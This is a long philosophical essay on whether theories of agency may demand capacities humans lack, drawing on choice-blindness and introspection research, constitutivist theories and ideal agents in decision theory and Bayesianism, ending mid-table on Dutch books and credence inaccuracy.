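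Southwood (2015), in *The Relevance of Human Nature*, accepts the verdict on Bill but objects to the queue argument. What is typical of human beings need not belong to human nature. Most people could not bring themselves to turn up naked at the office, but social norms cause this inability, and someone who spent enough time among naturists could probably get over it. Southwood suggests that a trait belongs to human nature only if the person could have done little or nothing to change it. Suppose Bill's inability meets this condition, so that he would have been just as unable to stop even if he had taken anti-dumping classes and read about the environmental damage. Southwood says it is then far from obvious that Bill is doing wrong.

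This seems right, though it helps critics of demanding theories less than they might hope. Southwood himself thinks such cases are extremely rare. Selfish people can change, as Scrooge does in Dickens's story, even if they usually don't. A critic would have to show both that people cannot bring themselves to comply and that nothing they might have done earlier would have changed this.

Wiens's reply bears more directly on agency, because it concerns what an ability is. He compares two people who set out to write a book. Danny quits after a week because it is harder than he expected. Claudia, who writes impeccable prose, keeps going for a year, then stops out of despair and lack of confidence. She tries again with a new idea, stops for the same reasons, and gives up for good after several more attempts. Wiens thinks that Danny may well be able to write a book but that Claudia is unable to.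 He proposes that a person can do something if and only if she would tend to succeed after repeated attempts in good faith. On this account, a lack of motivation can amount to an inability.

Estlund (2015), in *Reply to Wiens*, answers that Claudia is able to write a book and merely stops trying. He offers two cases against Wiens's good-faith test. Tal, a lawyer, gives up his practice to write, works hard for months, and then reluctantly decides that he would rather be a lawyer. Janna believes, correctly, that she must keep her money out of apartheid South Africa, and she does so for a long time at great cost before giving in and investing. Both made serious efforts and failed, so the test implies that Tal was unable to write a book. It also implies that Janna was unable to keep her money out and was therefore not required to. Estlund finds both results implausible.

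Tal's case is quite different from Claudia's, because Tal changes his mind about what to do, whereas Claudia still wants to finish her book. Janna's case is closer to Claudia's, and it is hard to believe that Janna had no duty to hold out. Estlund also allows that motives can sometimes destroy an ability. Someone climbing a very tall ladder first becomes reluctant to go on and, higher up, may become too frightened to think straight. On Estlund's view, he is unable to go on only once he is that frightened.

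Estlund's argument relies on the moral verdict that Bill and Janna plainly have duties, so they must have the corresponding abilities. It therefore supports a generous reading of "could" under the norms-only version of the constraint, which concerns standards for acting well. A theory of what agency is offers no such verdicts, because saying that agents need a capacity Bill lacks does not excuse him from any duty.

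Estlund's test faces a further difficulty when the capacity is a power over one's own will, as it often is in theories of agency. Suppose a theory holds that agents must be able to stick to their plans when they are discouraged. Claudia can do this by Estlund's test, because if she tried to stick to her plan and did not give up, she would stick to it. But that is true of everyone, including people who abandon every plan they make. The clause "and not give up" assumes the capacity that the test is supposed to detect. To find out whether people have perseverance or self-control, one has to look at what happens when they sincerely try, as Wiens does.

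### Checking 138 beliefs by truth table

Philosophers have often supposed that a rational agent's beliefs must be consistent, and have assumed that the agent has ample mental resources for keeping them so. Christopher Cherniak (1983) complained that philosophers almost universally idealized the agent's memory, and gave W. V. Quine's influential model of human belief as an example. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), he calculated what it would take to check a modest number of beliefs for consistency by truth table.

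A truth table has one line for each way in which a set of simple statements could be true or false. A set of beliefs is consistent if all of them are true on at least one line. One statement needs two lines, and each additional statement doubles the number, so the table for 138 independent statements has 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹.

Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, and let it run for 20 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed. If a proton is about 10⁻¹⁵ metres across, the sum is as follows:

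- Time for one line: 10⁻¹⁵ m ÷ (3 × 10⁸ m/s) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds
- Time available: 20 billion years ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds
- Lines checked: 6.3 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ ≈ 2 × 10⁴¹

The machine would get through a little more than half of the table. It could have finished a table for 137 statements, which has about 1.7 × 10⁴¹ lines, and this explains the choice of 138. With a more exact figure for the diameter of a proton, 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, the machine could check only about 1.1 × 10⁴¹ lines, too few even for 137 statements. The exact figures hardly matter, because doubling the machine's speed would let it handle only one more statement.

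Everybody has more than 138 beliefs, which is too many to check by truth table within the limits of human biology or with any tool. If a theory of agency required agents to check all their beliefs this way, it would require a capacity that humans "could have" only in the sense that having it is logically possible.

But the calculation only rules out checking consistency with a truth table. A woman might believe that the first domino in a row of 138 will fall, that each domino will knock over the next, and that the last one will stay standing. Her beliefs involve 138 simple statements, so their truth table is too long for Cherniak's machine to check. Yet she can find the contradiction in 137 short steps by following the row from one end to the other, and most people would see it sooner. Consistent beliefs can be even easier to check. Someone who believes 138 unrelated things, such as that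 it is raining and that Lima is in Peru, only needs to notice that nothing prevents them from all being true.

These shortcuts depend on how the beliefs are connected, and nobody has found one that is fast for every possible set. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that a very wide class of problems, roughly those whose solutions are quick to verify, can be turned into the question of whether a logical formula is true on every line of its truth table. A set of beliefs is inconsistent exactly when the formula that denies their conjunction is true on every line, so a fast general test for consistency would also give a fast way to solve all those problems. In practice people still check large sets of statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* mentions checking the consistency of the specifications for a circuit board or a conference schedule.

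A theory that requires agents to detect every inconsistency probably asks too much of human beings, whatever method they use, but requiring them to notice simple contradictions and respond to them does not. Cherniak's example also doesn't refute a theory on which an agent's beliefs must *be* consistent, since they could be consistent without anyone having checked. Humans may fail to meet that requirement for other reasons, and whether an ideal agent could still serve as a standard for us is a separate issue. To show that humans lack a capacity, a critic has to consider every way in which they might exercise it, not just show that the method in the logic textbook would take too long.

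### What does it take to know that humans have a capacity?

The known-capacity version adds a demand for evidence, and it matters a good deal what kind of evidence counts.

Introspection is the easiest kind of evidence to obtain. A woman deciding whether to move abroad can notice herself weighing one consideration against another, and it would be strange to say that nobody knows whether humans can do this. But experiments on self-knowledge suggest that introspection is a less reliable guide to what caused her decision than to how her thinking seems to her.

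Everyday practice is better evidence of what people can do than of how they do it. A couple who save for ten years and then buy a house have shown that they can carry out a long-term plan, and no laboratory result could make that doubtful. But their success doesn't show how they did it. A shared intention may have guided them throughout, as Michael Bratman's planning theory would predict, or the bank may have moved the money every month while they seldom thought about it.

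Experiments can separate explanations like these, because a psychologist can vary one factor and hold the others steady. But most experiments are short and take place in unusual conditions. If volunteers fail to reflect on their motives during a half-hour task, this may show only that they can reflect in some situations but not others.

What counts as enough evidence also depends on how the capacity is defined, and philosophers disagree about that even for beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two positions. Daniel Dennett holds that we can appropriately attribute mental states to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Everyday life supplies plenty of evidence of that kind. Most defenders of the standard theory of action require internal states that represent the world, which are harder to establish. Kim Sterelny has argued that drives, which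 may be simpler mechanisms that represent nothing, can sometimes explain behaviour as well as desires do. Two philosophers could therefore agree about everything a person or an animal does and still disagree about whether we know that it has desires.

Experiments should not be required for every capacity, since people knew they could make promises long before there were psychologists. The evidence required should depend on the claim. Ordinary observation is enough for a capacity defined by its results, such as carrying out a ten-year plan, but a capacity defined by its inner workings needs more controlled evidence.

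Even with that policy, the known-capacity version ties theories of agency to the psychology of their day. In the first half of the twentieth century, many American psychologists were behaviourists, who held that a scientific psychology should study observable behaviour and not explain it by thoughts and intentions. A philosopher of the 1930s who allowed herself only the capacities that these psychologists recognized would have had to remove intentions from her theory of agency. Her successors could have put them back a few decades later, when cognitive psychology had become respectable. Neither revision would have reflected a change in agency itself, since people went on forming intentions the whole time.

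The evidence is also limited because psychologists have only been able to study people who grew up with particular schools and social norms. These people's failures may reflect their upbringing more than their nature, as with the office workers who cannot imagine arriving at work naked. Treating such failures as the limit of what agency could involve would be a version of the parochial realism that Flanagan wanted to avoid.

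A defender of the known-capacity version might reply that every empirical theory depends on the evidence of its time. Astronomers revise their theories when they get better telescopes, and nobody thinks they should have waited. But thin evidence is a reason only for less confidence, and astronomers don't limit their theories to planets already seen. In the 1840s, that limit would have excluded the correct explanation of the irregularities in Uranus's orbit, which was the undiscovered planet Neptune.

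The defender could loosen the rule by letting "known" cover whatever people would know after a long enough inquiry. The rule would then no longer depend on current psychology. But such an inquiry would presumably find all and only the capacities that humans have, so the rule would no longer set a separate standard of evidence. Under it, a theory of agency could require only capacities that humans actually have, and the argument from clear cases already supports that limit.

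## Do humans have the psychology that leading theories describe?

The argument from clear cases refutes a theory of agency only if people lack a capacity that the theory requires. Harry Frankfurt, Christine Korsgaard, David Velleman and Paul Katsafanas all make agency depend on how people relate to their own motives, and psychologists have collected evidence since the 1970s that people often misjudge those motives. How much this evidence matters depends on what each theory requires, and none of the four makes agency simply a matter of knowing why one acts.

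### Standing back from a desire

Frankfurt's theory requires people to have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. These can conflict with first-order desires, as when an addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. Frankfurt calls a creature that never cares which of its desires it acts on a "wanton". He denies that a wanton is a person, however clever it is at getting what it wants.

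People plainly can reflect on their motives and endorse or reject them, as anyone who has tried to give up smoking has done. But they don't seem to do this all the time. Baril (2020), in *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control*, reads Frankfurt as offering an account of all agency, and objects that actions without self-reflection would then not count as genuinely human. In his own version, an agent need only be *disposed* to endorse her motive, which avoids a regress in Frankfurt's view, and endorsement is a matter of dialogue rather than self-inspection. A woman who absentmindedly puts the kettle on could then be an agent in the full sense if she would endorse her motive when asked. People surely meet that condition much of the time, but the woman might mistakenly endorse a motive that was not the one that moved her.

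Korsgaard holds that agency requires reflective endorsement and unity. A person who feels an urge to hit someone can notice the urge and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. Korsgaard thinks that while the person is reflecting, she cannot act without an answer. Most adults can ask this question, but it is less clear whether their answer controls what they do next.

Unity looks like a more vulnerable requirement, but ordinary weakness of will is not a counterexample to Korsgaard's theory. She follows Plato's *Republic*, which compares the soul to a city, and treats unity as a matter of degree, so a badly governed person still acts, but defectively. On her view, a man who resolves at breakfast to stop drinking and is in the bar by six is acting defectively.

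Mosdell (2012), in *Representing Ourselves as Rational Agents*, raises a different doubt about unity, arguing that no single account can represent human rational agency. In his view, people need the capacities to think about what they would do in other circumstances, to make sense of themselves and to organize their activities over time, but the models of these capacities don't fit together. On its own, this is a weak objection to Korsgaard, because Mosdell compares his models to anatomists' models of blood vessels, and a body that needs several models is still one body. The objection would be stronger if the models also prescribed conflicting actions for one person, as Mosdell thinks they do, because that person could not then follow all the prescriptions on a single principle.

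### Aiming to understand oneself

Velleman holds that everyone who acts aims to understand what they are doing. His 1989 book, *Practical Reflection*, opens with someone who is walking up Fifth Avenue, suddenly cannot think why, and stops. Velleman takes the halt as a sign of a desire to understand what one is doing, a desire that usually goes unnoticed because people mostly keep to actions they can make sense of.

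That one person stops walking when she forgets where she is going is weak evidence for a desire present in every action. She may have stopped only because she didn't know which way to turn. But Velleman's claim is also hard to refute by showing that people misunderstand themselves, since people can have an aim even if they often fail to achieve it. Evidence against him would have to show that people do not care whether their actions make sense to them.

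Katsafanas says that every action aims at what he calls equilibrium. An action is in equilibrium if the agent approves of it and would still approve if she knew more about her motives for it. Suppose a father punishes his son, thinking it is for the boy's good, when he is venting his temper after a bad day at work. If he would be ashamed to learn this, his action is in disequilibrium. If he would shrug and punish the boy anyway, it is in equilibrium, even though he was just as wrong about his motive. An action can therefore be in equilibrium without the agent knowing her motives, as long as she would still approve of it if she knew more about them.

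### The stockings and the switched photographs

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In their best-known study, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* reports that the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the vote, from left to right.

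When the interviewers asked people to explain their choices, nobody mentioned position. When they suggested that position had played a part, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. The experimenters had been trying, without success, to influence choices by changing the smell of the garments, and had not planned to study position.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices by drawing on general beliefs about why anyone makes such choices. A shopper might say she chose a pair of stockings for its quality because she believes that people choose stockings for quality. Such explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and is one that people expect to matter.

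Another of their experiments supports this more directly. They gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Omitting the passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect. Those who had read the passage were therefore no better at judging its effect, even though the reactions were their own.

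These studies cannot show how often people are wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected mistakes. They admit this, but add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The stocking result also cannot show which people chose the right-hand pair because of its position. Twenty-one people picked it, and about 13 would have done so if position had no effect.

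In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected. Participants then had to explain their choice while holding the wrong photograph.

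Participants noticed the switch at the time in 46 of the 354 trials that had one, or 13%. Including every later claim to have noticed raises the figure to at most 26%. Participants detected more switches when they could look for as long as they liked, but not when the two faces looked less alike.

Raters who did not know which trials involved a switch found the explanations for switched faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some explanations were certainly invented. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman but was handed a picture of a dark-haired one might say he had chosen her for her dark hair. Other explanations could only have come from the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Many were too general to assign to either face.

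People sometimes invent reasons without knowing it, but this doesn't show that they chose without reasons. A participant could prefer the blonde because of her smile, lose track of which face he had pointed to, and invent a reason for choosing the one in front of him. His explanation would be false, but his choice would have been no less reasonable than it seemed at the time.

### How the findings have fared in replication

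Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but that no research programme continued its work. To remedy this, they proposed choice blindness, their name for the effect in the photograph experiment. Other laboratories also studied the effect, and Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, reported that it had been replicated in a variety of domains and that people even come to like the substituted option better.

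Choice blindness is therefore fairly well established, but the size of the effect varies a good deal. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants detected 34% of the switches among neutral faces and only 18% among sad ones. With neutral faces, 33 of the 60 caught at least one switch. The adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* detected about a tenth of the switches as they happened, but more than half on a separate measure that included later claims to have noticed. Children choosing between toys noticed at least half of the switches immediately.

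People who don't report a switch may still have noticed it. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) varied how competent the experimenter appeared in three experiments. Participants reported more switches when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Presumably some people who accept the wrong photograph from a competent-looking scientist assume the mistake is their own or think it would be rude to mention it.

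*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) found that participants' pupils widened on switched trials whether or not they reported anything. It concludes that people detect the switches but hesitate to say so. That conclusion may be premature, since pupils could respond to a surprise that never reaches awareness. But if even some of the silent participants knew, then some of the apparent self-deception in the 2005 study was politeness, and the original figures overstate how blind people are to their choices.

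The evidence from the stocking study is less consistent. *Right-side Bias* mentions a 2006 replication by Anton Kühberger and colleagues with mixed results, and it lists many experiments in which people favoured the item in the middle. Evidently, shoppers don't generally favour the item on the right. Nisbett and Wilson's main claim requires only that people fail to recognize what influenced them, whichever position they favour.

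A philosophical objection to the study may be more damaging. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process. A shopper may know that she looked at the stockings, compared them and came to prefer one, without knowing that its place on the table helped to cause her preference. The distinction is sound, and it means the study doesn't refute the everyday claim that people know they are deliberating. It helps Frankfurt less, because his agent has to know which desire is moving her in order to endorse the right one.

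### Doris's doubt about agency, and his way out

John Doris (2015), in *Talking to Our Selves*, used findings like these to mount a sceptical argument. His target is *reflectivism*, the view that people exercise agency when accurate reflection on themselves guides what they do. He calls a cause of behaviour a *defeater* if the person would not accept it as a reason for what she did, were she aware of it. The position of the stockings is a good example, because nobody thinks that lying on the right makes a pair better. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

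1. Where a defeater is at work, the person is not exercising agency.
2. For almost any particular action, nobody can confidently rule out a defeater.
3. Therefore nobody is justified in saying, of almost any particular action, that the person was exercising agency.

The conclusion is about what people are entitled to believe. Even if it were true, people might still exercise agency all day without anyone being able to say when.

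The second premise is the weak one. Experimenters have found unwelcome influences in situations they designed to find them, and many of these influences are small. If a candidate gains a few votes from being first on the ballot, most of her voters would have chosen her anyway, for reasons they would happily give. Doris answers that many small influences may add up, but they may also counteract one another. Doubt about trivial choices also doesn't automatically extend to important ones, because a person deciding whether to leave her husband has far weightier considerations than a shopper choosing among four identical pairs of stockings.

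Nisbett and Wilson report Bibb Latané and John Darley's finding that people become less likely to help someone in distress as the number of other witnesses grows. Participants persistently denied that the other witnesses had influenced them. Hardly anyone would consider the presence of five other people a good reason to ignore what sounds like a seizure.

Doris rejects the sceptical conclusion. He thinks people do exercise agency, so he gives up the idea that agency depends on accurate reflection. This reasoning is close to the argument from clear cases. On his account, people exercise agency when their actions express their values, which are lasting desires that are important to them and that they treat as justifying their plans. A nurse who stays late with a frightened patient may express her values even if she has no idea why this patient affected her and the last one didn't.

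He also thinks that people help one another become agents. They explain themselves to friends and colleagues, who question the explanations and hold them to what they have said. An explanation can help in this way even if it is false. For example, a banker might quit after a quarrel with his boss and tell everyone that he left to teach. Having said so, he might apply for a training course and be a devoted teacher ten years later. His mistaken account of his motive would have helped him live by something he values.

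Stories like this fit Velleman's theory almost as well as they fit Doris's. The banker did what would make him intelligible, which is what Velleman says everyone tries to do. So the experiments on self-report may offer some support for a theory of self-understanding, even though they seem to count against it. Nisbett and Wilson stressed how readily people answer when asked why they did something. But because an experimenter was asking, their readiness shows that people like to have an answer for others, while Velleman's theory requires that they want one for themselves when nobody is asking.

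Doris's account demands much less of human psychology than reflectivism does, so people are much more likely to satisfy it. But it has trouble distinguishing actions that express a value from actions that merely happen to agree with one. The nurse might have stayed because she dreaded going home. If any action that fits a person's values expresses them, agency becomes too easy to achieve. A stricter test would have to consider what actually moved her, and then the defeaters could become a problem again.

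### Can reflection do what philosophers want from it?

Doris doubts that people reflect accurately. Hilary Kornblith (2012), in *On Reflection*, argues that reflection could not do what philosophers expect of it even if people were better at it. Philosophers tend to suppose that an unexamined belief or desire is in some way defective, and that examining it fixes the defect. But the examination produces a new belief or desire, such as the belief that one's reasoning was sound, and this new state is itself unexamined. If being unexamined is a defect, the new state has it too, and examining that state would only produce another unexamined one. If being unexamined is not always a defect, the original belief or desire may have been fine without reflection.

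The argument applies to Frankfurt. Suppose that a woman's desire for a cigarette does not count as her own until she has endorsed it. Her second-order desire to be moved by that craving, or not to be, is also a desire, and it might come from advertising or her mother's nagging. Being about another desire does not make it her own, so something else must. Baril's disposition to endorse avoids an endless series of actual endorsements, but Baril must still explain why that disposition belongs to the agent more than her craving does.

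Kornblith also cites psychological evidence that people who check their own reasoning often find good reasons for what they already believed, and end up more confident but no more accurate. The stocking study shows how this can happen. A shopper who asked herself whether she had chosen well would probably have noticed a fine weave or a pleasant sheen and felt surer, without thinking about the stockings' position.

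Reflection can still be useful. A doctor who goes back over a diagnosis with a checklist will catch some of her errors. But Kornblith argues that reflection is one more psychological process, with its own causes, and that how well it works depends on the circumstances. Korsgaard could reply that a person deciding what to do cannot regard her reflection that way. From her point of view, it is up to her whether to act on the urge to hit someone, and she cannot settle the question by consulting a psychological report. That is true of how deliberation seems from the inside, but it leaves open whether stepping back gives people the control they seem to have. How deliberation seems cannot be evidence that it does.

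### Leffler against Katsafanas

Katsafanas's claim about equilibrium is unusual because it looks too easy to satisfy. Leffler describes a mugger who shoots at a man's head and misses, but the bullet ricochets and hits the man anyway. The mugger approves of what he did, and learning more about his motives would not change his mind, so his action is in equilibrium even though the bullet hit the man only by luck. Leffler also imagines someone who observes his thoughts and desires without ever engaging with them. This person might approve of everything that results without controlling any of it.

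Leffler's main objection is that people approve of their actions based on their values, and values are easy to manipulate. Politicians and preachers can instil them, and people can also acquire them through wishful thinking. For example, a young man in a cult might give his savings to its leader and approve of the gift. He would still approve if he learned every motive behind it, because the cult has taught him to admire obedience. By the equilibrium standard, he would therefore be an excellent example of someone in control of his actions.

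Katsafanas might answer that the aim of overcoming resistance provides a further test, which bad values fail. Leffler replies with the example of religious ascetics. Katsafanas, like Nietzsche, thinks people should reject ascetic values because they fail this test. But a successful ascetic who fasts, keeps silence and gets up to pray at three in the morning clearly controls what he does, even if he is misguided.

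The manipulation objection is persuasive about the cult, but it can't apply to every value that comes from outside a person. Everybody gets values from somewhere, and parents who teach a child to be honest also instil a value she did not choose. If an outside origin were enough to destroy control, nobody would have any. Leffler needs to explain how manipulation differs from upbringing. Doris does too, because the young man's gift expresses his values as clearly as the nurse's late shift expresses hers.

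Katsafanas also claims that every action aims at meeting and overcoming resistance, which is how he interprets Nietzsche's "will to power". He supports this with a theory of drives. A desire aims at an object and ends when the person gets it, while a drive aims at its own expression, and its objects are occasions for that expression. Hunger, for instance, returns after every meal and is not directed at any particular food. Katsafanas argues that all human actions spring from drives and that actions which spring from drives aim at overcoming resistance, so all human actions have this aim.

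Leffler disputes the premise that all actions spring from drives, since it is hard to believe that a drive lies behind writing an academic paper or wanting to watch Tottenham Hotspur play football. Katsafanas responds to such cases by saying that a small action may be part of a larger one, as moving a pen across the page is part of writing a text, and that the desires behind such actions come from drives. Leffler accepts that small actions belong to larger ones but sees no reason why the larger ones should not come from desires. Nearly everyone agrees that desires move people, so a theory that puts a drive behind every desire has to show what drives explain that desires do not.

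Watching television is a particularly difficult case for Katsafanas, because viewers don't try to make a sitcom harder to see. Katsafanas suggests that following the programme involves a little resistance and that the viewer aims at that resistance. But something can meet resistance without aiming at it. Leffler points out that a shelf meets resistance in holding up a book, though it has no aims. It is more natural to say that the viewer wants to enjoy the story and would welcome less effort.

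Katsafanas also cites evidence that people are most satisfied by activities that are challenging but within their abilities, which fits the experience of climbers and chess players. This shows that some challenges satisfy people, but not that people seek a challenge whenever they act. The case against Katsafanas here seems very strong, because his claim covers every action and a single evening spent relaxing on the sofa is enough to put it in doubt.

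Leffler argues that the theories of other leading constitutivists, including Korsgaard and Velleman, also rest on implausible assumptions about agency. His own version of constitutivism starts from beliefs and desires, with a norm of taking the means to one's ends, so it assumes a psychology that few people doubt we have.

### Frequent failure and full agency

A defender of the more demanding theories can argue that failing in these experiments does not show that people lack the capacity. Johansson and colleagues do not doubt that humans can form "very specific and detailed prior intentions". They claim only that researchers should not take such intentions for granted in everyday tasks. Their results also suggest that people do better when they are alert. Participants who caught one switch became suspicious and started to monitor the experimenter. When the experimenters discarded every trial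 after a participant's first detection, the overall detection rate fell. Alertness probably explains part of the difference, although observant people would also catch more switches than others without any extra effort.

The defence works well for capacities that people obviously use at times, such as wanting to be rid of a desire or asking whether an urge is a reason. It is less certain to work for accurate knowledge of one's motives. If people who sincerely tried to find out why they acted were right only one time in five, Romy Jaster's success-rate test would probably imply that they lacked the ability and were occasionally lucky. The photograph experiment doesn't settle whether people have this ability, because the participants were trying to pick attractive faces, not to study themselves. Nisbett and Wilson allow that people are often right when the causes are noticeable and plausible.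 They deny that these correct reports come from introspection, but a theory that requires only accuracy is compatible with self-knowledge from other sources, as when a man learns that he is angry by noticing that he has been slamming doors.

Korsgaard, Velleman and Katsafanas can also say that they are describing full agency, which people reach only sometimes. All three allow for degrees. Korsgaard's agents can be more or less unified, Velleman's can understand themselves better or worse, and Katsafanas says that every action involves some activity and that equilibrium adds more. On this reading, a shopper's mistake about her stockings briefly makes her less than fully active, and her career or marriage would be a fairer test. Michael Bratman could say something similar about plans that people make and then forget.

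This is a reasonable reading of all three, but it cannot defend the claim that *every* action aims at overcoming resistance, because that claim must hold even when people fall short. It also creates a difficulty for constitutivists, who want norms that bind people simply because they act. If ordinary action needs only a belief and a desire, and full agency needs much more, then a woman can act all day without being a full agent, and she may ask why she should try to become one. Constitutivists cannot answer that acting already commits her to it unless they show that even her most thoughtless actions aim at something higher. That is a claim about human psychology, and there is still little evidence for it.

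## May a theory use an ideal agent that no human could be?

Someone who falls short of full agency, as Korsgaard or Velleman describes it, might still reach it at another time. Decision theorists and some moral philosophers use a more remote ideal, an agent with powers that no human could acquire, such as knowing every truth of logic or having an exact degree of confidence in every claim it can consider. The argument from clear cases does not count against these theories, because they do not make such powers a condition of being an agent. But the norms-only version of the constraint, which limits standards for acting well to what humans could do, would rule them out.

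### The ideal agent of decision theory

Decision theorists study how an agent should choose among options, often without knowing what will happen. They write A ≽ B when an agent likes option A at least as much as option B, and they usually assume that an ideal agent's preferences meet two conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

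With some further conditions about gambles, these assumptions imply that the agent chooses as if it had given every outcome a number, its utility, and always took the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. This result is called a representation theorem. It requires completeness because any two numbers can be compared, so no pair of numbers could represent an agent having no view about how two outcomes compare.

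Bayesians describe beliefs by degrees of confidence between 0 and 1, called credences, and hold that a rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability. Those laws give every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal agent must also be certain of all logical truths, however complicated, a requirement called logical omniscience. According to *Bayesianism for Non-ideal Agents* (2020), philosophers widely agree that this assumption is a problem for studying limited agents, but they have not found a satisfying way to drop it. Some proposals replace it with a different logical idealization, and others describe agents with no logical competence at all.

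People can have transitive preferences over a few options, but probably not over all possible options. A thousand options contain more than 166 million sets of three, too many for anyone to check one by one. As with consistent beliefs, though, a person may satisfy the condition without checking. Someone who cares only about rent has transitive preferences over every flat in the city. But most people care about several things at once, and they can then prefer one flat to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

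Completeness requires an agent to compare even options it has never considered. People could perhaps manage this in a thin sense, by picking something whenever asked. But a woman might be unable to say whether she would rather be a surgeon or a violinist, and still be unable to say after the hospital offers her another £100 a year. If she had liked the two careers exactly equally, the extra money would have made her prefer surgery. So she has no preference between them, and she isn't indifferent either. Many philosophers see nothing irrational in this. If they are right, completeness is a poor ideal for reasons that have nothing to do with human limits.

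No human could be logically omniscient. Cherniak's imaginary computer could not finish one truth table for 138 beliefs, and truth tables cover only the simplest part of logic. For the logic of "all" and "some", Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every statement, whether it is a logical truth, so even the fastest conceivable computer would not make a person logically omniscient. *Settling the Unsettled*, a discussion of the philosopher Julia Staffel's work, gives a more familiar example. Most people will understandably give an unproven mathematical theorem a credence of 0.5, while an ideal agent that accepted the axioms would already be certain of it.

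### Smith's fully rational self

In ethics, some philosophers use an ideal agent to work out what real people have reason to do. Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one, unaware that the bottle contains petrol. He wants to drink what is in the bottle, but he has no reason to. Philosophers who base reasons on desires can explain this by asking what he would want if he knew it was petrol.

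Michael Smith developed this idea in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his view, a person has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of her would want her to do it in her actual circumstances. This version has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and she deliberates correctly, which includes working her desires into a coherent whole. Smith also supposed that all fully rational people would come to want the same things for anyone in a given situation, so that some reasons would hold for everyone.

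No human meets these conditions, because even a modest choice can depend on thousands of facts that nobody has collected. The man with the petrol still has a reason to put the bottle down, and that reason does not seem to depend on whether he could ever become the ideal agent who would tell him to.

### Leaving features out and adding false ones

In the 1980s, Onora O'Neill drew a distinction that helps show when an ideal agent is harmless. A theorist *abstracts* when she leaves out a feature of people without denying that they have it, and *idealizes* when she attributes to them a feature they lack. For example, an economist abstracts if she says nothing about how much shoppers remember, but idealizes if she says they remember every price.

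If the premises of an argument leave out details but are true of real people, whatever follows from them is true of real people too. This is abstraction, and all reasoning involves it, so it cannot be a fault in itself. Idealization instead relies on a premise that is false of real people, such as that they have perfect memories, and the conclusion may then be false of everyone. O'Neill thought that critics of abstract moral principles had often confused abstraction with idealization.

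Jennifer Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, distinguishes descriptive idealizations, which simplify, like a physicist's frictionless plane, from normative ones, which show what perfect rationality would be. Carr thinks ideal epistemology, the study of what perfectly rational believers would believe, involves both. O'Neill's complaint about false premises applies to the descriptive kind, for instance when an economist predicts what shoppers will buy from what a perfect calculator would buy, but a philosopher who uses an ideal agent only as a standard does not claim that anyone has its powers.

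In 2005, Charles Mills criticized idealization on political grounds. He accepted that every moral theory recommends some values as ideals, but he objected to philosophers who model actual people and societies on the ideal case and treat reality as a minor departure from it. He argued that the capacities these philosophers describe are unrealistic even for privileged people, and more so for people whom oppression has kept from developing the abilities they were born with.

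An idealized capacity can hide a fact that the theory needs. Suppose a philosopher assumes that jurors weigh testimony by its quality alone. Her theory of knowledge will leave out the case of an all-white jury that disbelieves a truthful Black witness, and she may never notice the omission, because her imaginary jurors do not make that mistake. Alison Jaggar has a similar worry about idealizing methods in political philosophy. She thinks a method fails worst when it rationalizes principles that legitimize injustice, and that the principles it produces should be "followable in action".

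Smith's theory seems less vulnerable to Mills's charge. An adviser with all the relevant true beliefs would know about prejudice and how it had affected the person she was advising. But a philosopher can only imagine what she would advise, and he may give her his own blind spots. Mills's charge therefore doesn't undermine Smith's definition of a reason, but it is a fair warning to anyone who applies it.

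### Falling short by more or less

A standard that everyone fails can seem useless, because it doesn't distinguish a careful scientist from a conspiracy theorist. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, describes how this problem arises for Bayesians. Their standard framework classifies credences only as coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability perfectly, or incoherent. A natural remedy is to measure *how* incoherent someone's credences are.

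Suppose a man has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it will not. The two should add up to 1. If he treats his credences as fair prices for bets, he will pay 70p for a bet that returns £1 if it rains and 50p for one that returns £1 if it does not. He spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the size of the certain loss is one measure of his incoherence.

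His credences also have a degree of inaccuracy, which is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth value of its statement (1 if true, 0 if false).

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Certain loss | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it stays dry |
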